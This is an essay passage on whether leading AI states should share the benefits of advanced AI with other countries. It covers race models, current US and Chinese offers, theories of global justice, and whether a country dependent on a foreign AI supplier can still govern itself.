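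*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied benefit-sharing to companies, using a race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which a developer that neglects safety moves faster and so encourages its competitors to neglect safety too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of coming second can lead a player to deploy artificial general intelligence too early. Giving the second player a share weakens this fear. An equal split removes it, and each player then decides when to deploy by weighing the expected returns against the risk that the system will not do what its makers intended.

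A serious difficulty is that states can share only part of the prize, because military superiority is harder to divide than money. Suppose 65 of the 100 is power that only the winner can have. Even if the racers split the remaining 35 equally, winning is worth 65 more than losing, and cutting corners is again worthwhile, because a racer gains 6.5 and loses 6 by doing it. To prevent this, the winner would have to give the loser more than 20 of the 35, or convincingly promise not to use its power.

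States may also hurry for reasons that have little to do with the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes racing to impatience, disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest itself. Sharing the prize mainly weakens the contest, so a government that badly wants new medicines, or doesn't much care about risks to foreigners, might still move too fast.

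Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that slowing frontier AI worldwide over the long term would require some agreement with China, according to *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* in The Indian Express. Without one, he fears, Chinese developers could catch up or take the lead while American developers slowed down. His argument is about pace rather than sharing, but China would presumably want something in return for slowing down, and a share of the benefits is one thing the United States could offer.

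### Sharing technology instead

The case for sharing the prize does not apply to sharing the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that each want to be first to deploy a risky new technology. Both may learn more about it over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Choosing the powerful version improves a state's odds in the race but also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both. The harm of losing depends on "enmity" in the model, though a disaster is always worse than losing. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it safely.

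The model shows how the danger changes when a laggard becomes more capable, though it does not include an option to share technology. In an example with invented numbers that follows the same logic, a laggard would be 100 points worse off after a disaster and 60 points worse off if it lost the race. It expects to lose if it waits, but deploying early carries a 10% risk of disaster.

| Laggard's position | Chance of winning by deploying early | Expected loss if it deploys early | Loss if it waits | Better choice |
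|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 5% | 10 + 0.85 × 60 = 61 | 60 | Wait |
| After receiving technology | 30% | 10 + 0.60 × 60 = 46 | 60 | Deploy early |
| Same technology, but losing costs only 20 | 30% | 10 + 0.60 × 20 = 22 | 20 | Wait |

A gift of technology can thus draw a laggard back into a race it had given up. If the leader instead makes losing less painful, for example by promising a share of the proceeds, even a fairly capable laggard may prefer to wait. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, lowering enmity never increases the minimum risk of disaster, whereas making the laggard more capable can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Sharing the proceeds resembles lowering enmity, because it changes how much the laggard minds losing but does not improve its technology.

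Helping a laggard a lot can be safer than helping it a little. If enmity is high, a capable laggard will take risks with technology it doesn't yet understand. Once it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with less risk, so the danger falls. If enmity is moderate, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues caution against using these results as a general argument for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers. Reducing enmity directly may work better.

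Safety research may seem to be an exception. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that rivals all have an incentive to spread ways to make AI systems do what people intend. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that a leader may even share such technology without asking for anything in return, if doing so serves its interests.

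But partial safety improvements can backfire. In one low-enmity example from the model by Stafford and colleagues, states avoid deploying the most powerful versions of their technology while each attempt carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If research lowers this risk to just below 17%, they deploy those versions at every stage of the race, and the overall danger is higher than before. The danger falls again only if the technology becomes much safer. A leader might therefore do better to wait for a thorough safety solution before sharing it.

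The leader can also help stop a race by sharing technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a leader that passes on its older discoveries as long as the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable, the deal holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead doesn't fear the laggard enough to keep sharing. In one example, the deal works if the laggard is two discoveries behind, but not one or three.

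*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Stafford and Trager's model measures the gap in discoveries rather than time, so it can't show whether a seven-month lead is the right size for a deal. If it is, waiting is risky, because the opportunity could disappear whether the gap widens or closes.

### Allies, customers and sabotage

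In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen makes a broader strategic case for the United States to share the benefits of AI. Sharing could bring countries into a coalition on safe AI and secure the American lead, which might leave more time for safety work. For example, the United States could offer Taiwan protection and money in exchange for a secure supply of chips and stricter export controls against competitors. Justen cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. This American aid programme helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War, and it also strengthened American alliances and created markets for American goods.

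American think tanks have made similar arguments about chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets, and wanted the government to use chips as leverage in deals with geopolitical swing states. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wanted the United States to be the "AI partner of choice". It recommended helping other countries get valuable AI applications, partly so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own.

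A leading state that shares to win allies will not choose recipients by need. The Carnegie Endowment names India, Israel and Poland as partners that deserve better treatment, and none of them is among the world's poorest countries. A company looking for customers will likewise prefer people who may later pay the full price.

A leading state with a strong rival may worry more about an attack. Like MacAskill and Hadshar, Justen thinks a fearful rival might strike first, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on American data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the likelihood of Chinese sabotage as an open research question. Sharing could weaken the motive by making an American victory less threatening. If Chinese hospitals and companies used services that ran in those data centres, an attack would also hurt China. But cheap services would do little to reassure a government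 that fears military defeat.

Justen therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which substantially changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. A state shares power when, for example, it hands over the weights of a frontier model or gives another state a veto over major decisions about AI. The United States might have to share power to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Otherwise, China could give up its programme and receive little if the United States broke its word. A leading state can most easily give benefits that leave its lead intact, but these may not be enough to change a rival's behaviour.

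### What have they offered so far?

By late 2026, neither leading state had announced a treaty that obliges it to supply other countries with frontier AI. They had made offers of other kinds, which this table sorts by how much a recipient could rely on them:

| | United States | China | Wider groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty to supply frontier AI | None announced | None announced | None announced |
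| Money or technology already provided | Small export loans; commercial sales | Open-weight models from Chinese companies | — |
| Promises, proposals and declarations | Export promotion; Pax Silica | Training places; BRICS open-source community | New Delhi Declaration; UN Global Dialogue |

American policy has concentrated on selling AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and models to applications. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI and chips, with partners including Japan and South Korea. The declaration may help its members obtain technology, but it doesn't guarantee them any particular model or price. The Export-Import Bank's modest financing also helped American exporters, since it paid for American products.

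China directs more of its offers to developing countries. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese government, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and its members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no EU country. The agreement sets up the organisation, but the more specific offers come from President Xi Jinping's speeches.

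In July 2026 Xi announced 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. If about 130 countries shared them equally, each would get roughly eight a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not create a national AI industry. China, too, wants something in return. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, describes a Chinese package that combines training and infrastructure with a bid for more influence over global governance.

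On 13 September 2026 Xi proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS+, the enlarged group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* quotes his promise to support cooperation on large language models and hold training courses. He also proposed a shared cloud platform. The summit's joint declaration mentions neither the community nor the platform. ETV Bharat takes this as a sign that India and others are not fully convinced, but the omission is weak evidence because the declaration came out the day before Xi set out the details. China will chair the group in 2027 and could raise the proposal again.

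China's most useful contribution so far may be its companies' open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen family. An editorial in the Hindustan Times compares using closed models to renting and using open-weight models to owning, though owning means paying for the infrastructure. The editorial also objects that Chinese rules require models to align with the state's objectives, which matters if a foreign government uses the models to decide on loans or welfare.

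China may not keep publishing its best models. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on Chinese models. The Business Times' *Xi pitches China-led open-source AI ecosystem at Brics summit amid US rivalry* reports that a social media account that often signals official thinking has said China should limit access to the most powerful features. Countries that rely on Chinese models might then have to look elsewhere for better ones.

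The United States and China have also endorsed sharing in principle. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026) reports that they were among 86 countries that endorsed a declaration at India's AI summit in February 2026. It supports sharing AI equitably instead of concentrating it in a few hands, but it is not legally binding. (The BRICS declaration of September is also called the New Delhi Declaration.) At the United Nations, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Poorer countries can ask for access there, but the forum can't order a leading state to provide it.

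Some of the more concrete plans come from countries other than the two leading states. The National describes a joint supercomputer project in India involving the Emirati company G42, a university in Abu Dhabi, the American chip company Cerebras and an Indian computing centre. India and France have proposed cooperation based on open-access infrastructure and democratic values. The Hindustan Times editorial recommends this over relying on either Washington or Beijing. Such projects still need foreign chips, but they give recipients another option in negotiations.

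### Objections at home

Even if sharing would benefit a leading state overall, its government has to persuade the people who would pay. If the United States paid half of a $20 monthly subscription for 100 million people abroad, for example, it would spend $12 billion a year at list prices. That is under 2% of what five American companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, but the companies own the systems and collect most of the income. Justen notes that unless the government works closely with them, its gain from AI may be little more than extra tax revenue. O'Keefe adds that lack of money has been a persistent problem for arms control agreements, and that nobody can be sure states will be more generous with AI.

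Security officials object that more foreign users and data centres give spies more opportunities to steal model weights, and that some recipients might misuse what they receive. Justen lists ways to limit these risks, such as sharing models that are one to three generations old, offering narrow models for tasks such as healthcare, or monitoring how recipients use a model. Each precaution makes the offer less attractive, above all to a country that wants the newest models for cyber-defence.

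People who worry about losing the lead object even to sharing with friendly countries. CNAS supports AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but wants safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing power. The suggestion that China should hold back its most powerful features may reflect similar concerns in Beijing. So both leading states have reasons to offer other countries good AI while keeping the best for themselves.

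Paying other countries to hold back could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Justen warns that if states expect a reward for slowing down their AI programmes, they may first speed them up to gain bargaining power. A leading state could reduce this problem by also rewarding countries that never started one. That would cost more, though, and some of the money would go to countries that were never going to build dangerous AI.

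Self-interest gives the leading states little motive to help the poorest countries. Leading states might make large concessions to a rival that could start a dangerous race, and smaller ones to a country with a big market or an important place in the chip supply chain. A poor country with few AI users and no AI programme can offer diplomatic support and a promise not to host reckless developers. It may need help most, but a purely self-interested leading state might offer it next to nothing.

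## Is sharing across borders owed as a matter of justice?

A poor country has little to trade for a share of AI's benefits, so its best case for one is probably moral. If justice requires sharing, a leading state owes the poor country a share and is not free to stop giving, as it would be if sharing were only generosity.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, meaning those that could transform many areas of life and create enormous value. An opportunity to benefit isn't enough, since a farmer who may legally subscribe to a chatbot but has no electricity gets nothing from it. They leave open how the benefit arrives, so cheap access, better public services or cash could all satisfy the claim. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share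 some of the benefits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open their paper with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and it became standard only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, showed a similar device in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties in 1959. Most people would say that the Chamberlens did something wrong, but it is harder to say why. The paper offers five arguments that explain the wrong differently.

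### Five grounds for a claim to benefit

According to the human rights argument, people have a claim to any technology they need to secure their rights to adequate food, health care, shelter and education. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration supports this argument. Latin American delegates championed its clause on sharing in scientific advancement because they thought economic development required access to science. But the argument doesn't depend on the Declaration, only on the premise that severe need gives people claims on others. People in need have a claim on their own state first. If it fails or can't help, the duty passes to whoever is able to, which may include a company that controls the technology.

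This argument is clearest in an epidemic that only one drug can stop. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet like that drug, because people can usually secure their rights without it. They therefore suggest a looser test, under which a technology qualifies if it is the best feasible means of securing a right. Mobile phones, for example, have helped poor people earn a living and get health information. The case for sharing AI depends heavily on this looser test, and AI may not always pass it, since a clinic may do more good with two extra nurses than with a chatbot. The claim also ends once everyone's rights are secure, although AI could delay that by raising the standard of health and education that people can reasonably expect.

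Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. A strict consequentialist holds that everyone must always bring about the best available outcome, which would settle the question but demands more than most people accept. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the weaker premise that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. This duty covers every kind of benefit and every possible recipient, including people already fairly comfortable.

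The argument's weak point is cost, because frontier models are very expensive to build. The paper's reply is that even a large cost can be minor compared with the benefit to billions of people. Some philosophers disagree, holding that morality can't demand a very large sacrifice however much good it would do. But the cost of sharing a model differs from the cost of building it. A company that has already trained a model for paying customers may be able to serve a few million more people fairly cheaply, though serving billions would take a lot of computing power.

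Luck egalitarians think it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and where someone is born is a matter of luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. If people with good luck have a duty to reduce this unfairness, and technology strongly affects how people's lives go, then they should use technology to reduce it. The duty extends to everyone who is worse off through bad luck, and it grows as the gap widens.

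Many people think the lottery of birth is unfair but deny that it obliges them to share. The argument from this unfairness also doesn't explain why the fortunate should share technology rather than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries are not making the transfers that fairness requires, so the duty passes to people who can help in other ways. This practical reason would be much weaker if a leading state paid generous cash grants instead.

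The argument from shared knowledge is more specific to technology. AI developers use logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, publicly funded research, and data that millions of people put online. According to a norm of science, those who draw on shared knowledge should add to it. People who support the work today, such as miners, teachers and taxpayers, should also get a fair return, which wages and taxes may not provide.

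The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that merely receiving a benefit puts anyone in debt. If a stranger throws a good book through your window, you don't have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies aren't passive recipients, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the companies owe something to everyone. A young child or a fisher on a remote island may have contributed nothing to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace contributions person by person, so sharing with everyone is the best practical policy. This justifies a rough division among probable contributors better than it justifies a claim for people who clearly contributed nothing. One could include them by adding the premise that humanity owns the earth's natural resources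 in common, but that premise is more controversial than the rest of the argument.

The last argument is that those who profit from an unjust world economy, or have the power to change it, share a duty to put it right. Countries trade under rules backed by sanctions, and those rules shape the lives of people who never chose them. Some look unjust, because they often protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poorer ones to competition, or let governing elites sell their country's resources without restraint. AI companies profit from global supply chains, so the duty would include them.

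The obvious remedy for unfair trade rules is to make them fairer. Sharing AI is a substitute for when governments won't agree to do that, and the argument would apply much less if the rules were already fair. The argument also assumes that international rules do a lot to keep poor countries poor, which some opponents dispute.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that the five arguments together create a strong reason to share, though other considerations might outweigh it in particular cases. They do not think any single argument proves their case. When people lack food or medicine, all five arguments favour helping them. Once people have the essentials, the human rights argument no longer applies, and the remaining arguments depend on premises about luck, debt or beneficence that many people reject. So the case is much stronger for a minimum than for an indefinite share of whatever AI earns, and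 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't specify how large that share should be.

### Equality without borders

Some philosophers hold that justice requires more than giving poorer countries a share of the gains. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed the difference principle, which permits economic inequality only if it works to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* stresses that he applied it only within a single state. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that this limit made no sense in an interdependent world. He thought that if trade and investment join countries in one system of cooperation, that system should meet the same standard as a national economy. On this view, a leading state would have to show that the inequality created by its AI wealth works to the greatest benefit of the world's poorest people.

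In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) similarly argues that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly affects an American's prospects, but being born in the United States rather than Mexico affects them enormously. He holds that someone has to justify this difference to the person born in Mexico, who did nothing to bring it about.

Pogge's practical proposal was modest. Each country would control its own natural resources but pay a tax on any it extracted, and on pollution. He suggested raising up to 1% of world output, then about $270 billion a year, for the world's poor. A tax of $2 on each barrel of crude oil would have covered about a sixth of that. Governments would receive the money as an entitlement and owe no political favours in return, though a corrupt government could lose its payments. An AI dividend on these terms would avoid bargaining in which a leading state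 trades benefits for diplomatic support.

Beitz and Pogge both later put more weight on other arguments. Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, observes that Beitz came to stress the harmful effects of inequality, while Pogge based his case on human rights. As far as Miller knew, neither had explicitly given up on global equality. They had found that less controversial premises would support most of their conclusions.

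### Why duties might be weaker abroad

Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that people owe each other equality only as members of the same state. Because a state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, they are partly responsible for those laws and can demand a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. No authority makes and enforces laws in this way for the whole world. Foreigners still have humanitarian claims, which *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* describes as a threshold owed to everyone. Above that threshold, in Nagel's view, a rich country has no duty to reduce the inequality between itself and poorer countries.

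Nagel could accept the global egalitarian's point that nobody chooses to be born into a poor country, any more than into a poor family, because his argument rests on the relationship between citizens rather than on luck. Dictatorships are a harder problem for him. *Nagel on Global Justice* (Pomona College, 2018) points out that his case for equality is weaker in authoritarian states, where rulers might not claim to act in their subjects' name. It would be odd if people had less claim to economic justice because their government also denied them a voice.

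Abizadeh (2007) raises a different objection in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*. Shared institutions may be necessary to achieve justice, but it doesn't follow that people without them have no claims of justice on each other. They may instead have a duty to create the institutions. A leading state that blocked every international body for AI couldn't then argue that it owes nothing because no such body exists.

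The implications of Nagel's position could also change with the facts. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine an AI project that effectively becomes a world government. If the project imposed rules on everyone and claimed to act for humanity, the people under it would have something close to the relationship that Nagel thinks gives rise to egalitarian justice.

Rawls's own view of international justice, set out in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), is that richer peoples have a duty to assist "burdened" societies, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to sustain decent institutions. The assistance ends when the society can run its own affairs justly or at least decently. After that, inequality between peoples needs no special justification, according to the lecture notes *Global Justice* (2003).

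Rawls had two main reasons for the cut-off. He thought a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture, so a well-governed people can become richer by its own efforts if it wants to. He also imagined two peoples that start equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. As Drew explains in an outline of the argument, it seems wrong to tax the first people to support the second, but a principle of global equality would require taxing the first for as long as any gap remained.

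Pogge replies that outsiders help shape poor countries' institutions. Foreign companies bribe officials and foreign governments back the politicians they favour, which is easier when the foreigners are vastly richer. So even someone who cares only about decent institutions, as Rawls does in the international case, has a reason to limit inequality between countries. This is Pogge's best argument against Rawls, because it doesn't assume that equality matters in itself.

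The duty of assistance is more demanding than it may sound. *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?* notes that many of Rawls's critics agree that fulfilling it would end much of the world's poverty. *Global justice without end?* (2005) accepts a cut-off for assistance but argues that Rawls's is too low. It would continue assistance until the society receiving it respects a right to an adequate standard of living, which is more than subsistence.

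Miller defends a third position, centred on national self-determination. Self-governing peoples will make different choices about schools, saving and family size, and some will become richer than others. To keep them equal, an outside authority would have to continually move resources from the successful to the unsuccessful. Neither group would then live with the results of its own decisions, and Miller regards living with those results as part of self-government.

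Critics object that this leaves children worse off because of their grandparents' mistakes. Within a country, a government could in principle tax inheritances and give each child an equal start. Miller answers that nations can't do the same, because there is no single moment at which one generation replaces the next. That rules out a clean reset, but it doesn't justify leaving the children with the whole loss. A partial transfer could help them and still leave some link between a nation's choices and its wealth.

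Miller also questions the argument from luck. People don't choose to be born with a disability, just as they don't choose their nationality, yet most people think a disability justifies different treatment. So a characteristic being unchosen doesn't show that others should ignore it. *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011) contests this reasoning. In my view, the disability example supports Miller less than it seems to, because it justifies giving more to people with worse luck, whereas national privilege usually gives them less.

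Opportunities are also hard to compare across cultures. Miller imagines one village with a school but no church and another with a church but no school. People who disagree about the value of religion will disagree about which village is better off, and the world has no common culture to settle such questions. He admits that extreme cases are clear, such as that a typical French citizen has more opportunities than a typical citizen of Niger, but he thinks our concern in such cases may be with poverty rather than inequality.

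Miller rejects global equality but still holds that rich countries must respect human rights everywhere, refrain from exploiting vulnerable communities, and give all communities the opportunity to achieve self-determination and social justice. If a country can't govern itself without a certain level of AI capacity, the last of these duties gives it a claim to reach that level.

### What inventors and investors may keep

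The Chamberlens might have said that the forceps were theirs because they had made them, and that no mother was worse off than if the forceps had never existed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gave a similar example of a researcher who develops an effective drug and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick argued that the researcher takes nothing from anyone by refusing to sell, so nobody may force him to share.

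Nozick thought patents should expire, because an exclusive right stops people who would later have made the same invention independently. Palfijn's case shows that such independent invention can happen. Rival AI developers often match a new capability within months, so on Nozick's reasoning an exclusive right to it should probably be short. But its expiry would only free competitors to build their own systems, and a country that couldn't build one would still have no right to use somebody else's.

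Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that owning something places a duty on everyone else to keep away from it, and one person's labour doesn't obviously create duties for billions of others, especially if many people helped to produce the thing. They accept that inventors deserve a return and reject only a right to keep all the benefits, so an inventor can still deserve more than others. Article 27 also protects the material interests of authors.

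Pogge makes the related point that every economy has rules about who owns what, and somebody has to choose them. Opponents of redistribution tend instead to treat the existing market as natural and any tax as an interference with it. But poor countries sacrifice something under rules that let a leading state keep all its AI income, just as the leading state does under rules that require sharing. A libertarian will answer that some rules have priority because they respect what people have made or freely exchanged. The disagreement is therefore about whether property rights exist before political institutions, and facts about AI can't resolve it.

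A more practical objection is that companies may not build useful systems if they have to give away too much of their revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $100 billion and has a 60% chance of earning $200 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue is $120 billion, so investors fund it. Having to share 10% of any revenue would reduce their expected revenue to $108 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Having to share 20% would reduce it to $96 billion, so they wouldn't fund the project and there would be no revenue to share.

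This is a good reason to limit how much investors must share, but not to exempt them entirely. Some kinds of sharing reduce revenue much less than others. Most people in a poor country would never buy a subscription at the American price, so a company that offers them a cheaper one loses few sales as long as it can prevent resale. It may even gain if the price covers the cost of serving them. A state could also pay for access out of taxes, which would leave the developer's income largely intact.

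### When a leading state's income doubles

The theories are easier to compare in a single invented case. Suppose AI raises income per head in a leading state from $80,000 to $160,000, while income per head in country R stays at $4,000. The leading state used to be 20 times as rich as R and is now 40 times as rich. R has honest courts, elections and basic public services. Nobody there is starving, and AI has made nobody in R worse off so far.

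| Theory | What the leading state owes R | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Help only with any rights that remain unfulfilled | The claim stops once essential needs are met |
| Beneficence | A share, if giving it costs relatively little | The same money does more good in R |
| Luck of birthplace | More than before | The unchosen gap has doubled |
| Shared knowledge | Some return | AI draws on work by people in many countries |
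| Unjust economic rules | A remedy, if such rules hold R back | Those who benefit should help to correct them |
| Beitz's global difference principle | Terms that benefit the world's worst-off most | Global cooperation must meet the domestic standard |
| Nagel | No egalitarian share | The two peoples have no common sovereign |
| Rawls | No further assistance | R can already sustain decent institutions |
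| Miller | No duty to close the gap, but no exploitation | R may govern itself and live with its choices |
| Nozick | Nothing beyond respect for R's rights | The new income took nothing from R |

Among theories that require sharing, the amount owed could vary hugely. If the leading state has 300 million people, its total gain is $24 trillion a year. Dividing 1% of that among 2 billion people in countries like R would give each person $120 a year, or 3% of R's income per head. That would matter to a poor family but would hardly narrow the gap. A supporter of the global difference principle would probably demand far more, up to the point where a higher tax would shrink the gains so much that the poor lost too.

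Pogge's original tax might capture even less, because it falls on natural resources and pollution. He pointed out that it would add much more to the price of petrol than to that of a museum ticket. AI services would fall somewhere in between, since data centres use a lot of electricity but much of the value comes from software. To share AI income properly, his supporters would need a new tax base. They could defend one by treating knowledge, like oil, as a common stock, but they would then face the same difficulties as the argument from shared knowledge.

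In Rawls's story of the two peoples, the poorer one chose a quieter life, whereas R may have made no such choice. Suppose R saved, trained engineers and tried to buy chips, but the leading state refused to export them. R's income would then reflect the leading state's decision as much as its own, and it would no longer be plausible to tell R to live with the results of its choices. Miller's argument from national responsibility would give the leading state a much weaker defence against R's claim. Rawls could still say that R needs no assistance, though he would have to ask whether the terms of trade were fair.

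The case also changes if AI harms R. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from trade. If American AI replaced R's call centres and software firms, R might lose the tax revenue that pays its judges and teachers. R could then fall below Rawls's cut-off, and the duty of assistance would apply again. Nozick would probably still see no injustice, because a competitor who wins customers fairly violates nobody's rights.

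Even without such losses, the cut-off may move. If frontier models become necessary for cyber-defence, R might need access to them just to keep the institutions it has. Rawls and Miller would then require a leading state to provide that access, but not to make R rich. For a recipient state, this is probably a better argument than global equality, because even people who reject equality altogether could accept it. But R would have to show that it needs AI for self-government, and current evidence doesn't show this for most public services.

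Miller has another reason to worry about the doubled income. He thinks the main objection to global inequality is the unequal power that tends to come with it, since richer nations can set the terms of trade and negotiation to their own advantage. A leading state 40 times as rich as R could do so easily. Cash might not solve this problem, especially if R depended on the payments and the leading state could threaten to stop them.

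### A share of the benefits or a say in decisions

A claim to benefit from AI is separate from a claim to help govern it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend only the first, although they think the second is probably also sound for many advanced technologies. Pogge describes humanity's interest in natural resources as a "minority stake", which, like preferred shares, pays out but carries no control. A leading state could fully meet a claim to benefit and still make every decision about AI alone.

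A claim to a share of the benefits and a claim to a say in decisions also need different arguments. Poverty, bad luck or a contribution to knowledge may entitle someone to a share, but none of them shows that the person should help decide how a model is tested or when it is released. The usual grounds for a say in a decision are that it exposes people to serious risks or subjects them to somebody's power. Rich countries can claim a say on these grounds too. Denmark, for instance, has a weak need-based claim to a dividend, but a dangerous American model could harm Danes as easily as Kenyans. Philosophers who object to dependence itself would add that even a generous payment can leave the recipient under the giver's control.

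Suppose the leading state pays state R an annual dividend but decides alone whether to release a model that could help criminals attack R's hospitals. R receives its share of the benefits but also bears a risk it had no say in accepting. A larger dividend could compensate R for the risk without giving it any influence over the decision. Giving R a vote on the release would not by itself help a village in R that has no electricity.

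Pogge counts unequal influence over international decisions as a fault in the world order separate from economic inequality, so a resource dividend alone would not satisfy him. On Nagel's view, if R and the leading state shared decisions through a joint body that made binding rules for their citizens in those citizens' name, the citizens might come to owe each other more economically than humanitarian aid. A leading state that wanted to avoid that obligation would have a reason to offer R money or access but keep the decisions to itself.

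## Can a state govern itself while it depends on another's AI?

Suppose a leading state let every hospital, court and tax office in country R use its best models free of charge, but could stop the service on any day, for any reason. R would have the benefits it could be owed under most theories of justice, but whether it would still govern itself depends on what self-government requires.

Appeals to sovereignty don't settle the question, because the word has several meanings. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares AI with the fight over oil, distinguishes four meanings that states have used to suit their own interests. A state has international legal sovereignty if other states recognise it, and Westphalian sovereignty if no outside authority rules on its territory. Domestic sovereignty is effective control at home, and interdependence sovereignty is control over what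 crosses the border, which now includes data. The free service would leave R's legal status intact and might strengthen its control at home, for example by helping it collect taxes. But R would lose some control over what crosses its border, because its patients' records would go abroad for processing. The supplier's power to stop the service doesn't fit neatly into any of the four.

### Interference and domination

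*Self-determination as non-domination* (Young 2005) contrasts two ideas of self-determination that fit the problem better. Under the more familiar one, a people is self-determining if it controls a sphere in which outsiders have no authority and don't interfere. R would pass this test, since nobody abroad gives its ministries orders.

Young objects that a strong country can dominate a weak one without interfering, by setting the conditions under which the weak one has to act. In her example, the United States rarely tries to interfere in Mexico's internal affairs, but its decisions still narrow the options of Mexico's government and companies, because the two economies depend on each other and the United States is much more powerful. Formal independence may not help. Young supported a Palestinian state but doubted that declaring it sovereign would secure fair access to water while Israel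 remained so much stronger.

She therefore defines self-determination as non-domination. Outsiders should still normally stay out of a people's affairs. But peoples whose actions affect each other need joint institutions in which they have equal status, and a fair way to settle conflicts. Weak or poor peoples need enough support to pursue their own way of life and to negotiate competently.

Young based this model on indigenous peoples, who often want the surrounding state to help pay for their schools and health services while they run their own affairs. Young argues that these demands are consistent because a people without resources has little means of exercising its rights, though some neighbours of these peoples see a contradiction. By the same reasoning, a state can consistently ask for both AI and independence.

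Young wrote mainly about neighbouring peoples who share water, roads and labour markets. A country that buys a few chatbot subscriptions from a distant seller has little need for a joint government with that seller. The case for one becomes stronger as more of the country's public services run on the seller's machines.

The philosopher Philip Pettit reaches a similar view from the republican tradition, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master may change his mind. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke, 2016) explains how Pettit extends this idea to international politics. In his view, a state should be free from domination by other states, international bodies and powerful companies, because its citizens lose influence over their own government if somebody else dominates it. For example, citizens can't vote out a foreign supplier that their minister is afraid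 of offending.

### The trouble with a generous supplier

Suppose the leading state has supplied R with the free service for ten years without complaint. R's finance minister then drafts a tax on foreign technology companies, but drops it when a colleague wonders how the supplier would react. The leading state made no threat and may not know about the draft, but its power has changed R's law. Pettit would add that R was already dominated before anyone drafted the tax, because it could legislate freely only while the supplier tolerated it.

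Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) counts some refusals to supply as interference, such as that of a pharmacist who for no good reason won't sell an urgently needed medicine. A baker who stops giving away bread doesn't normally interfere with anyone's freedom. The difference depends on how badly people need the thing and whether they can get it elsewhere. An AI supplier therefore has little power over R if it is one of ten similar suppliers, but a lot if it is the only supplier of a system that R's hospitals can't work without.

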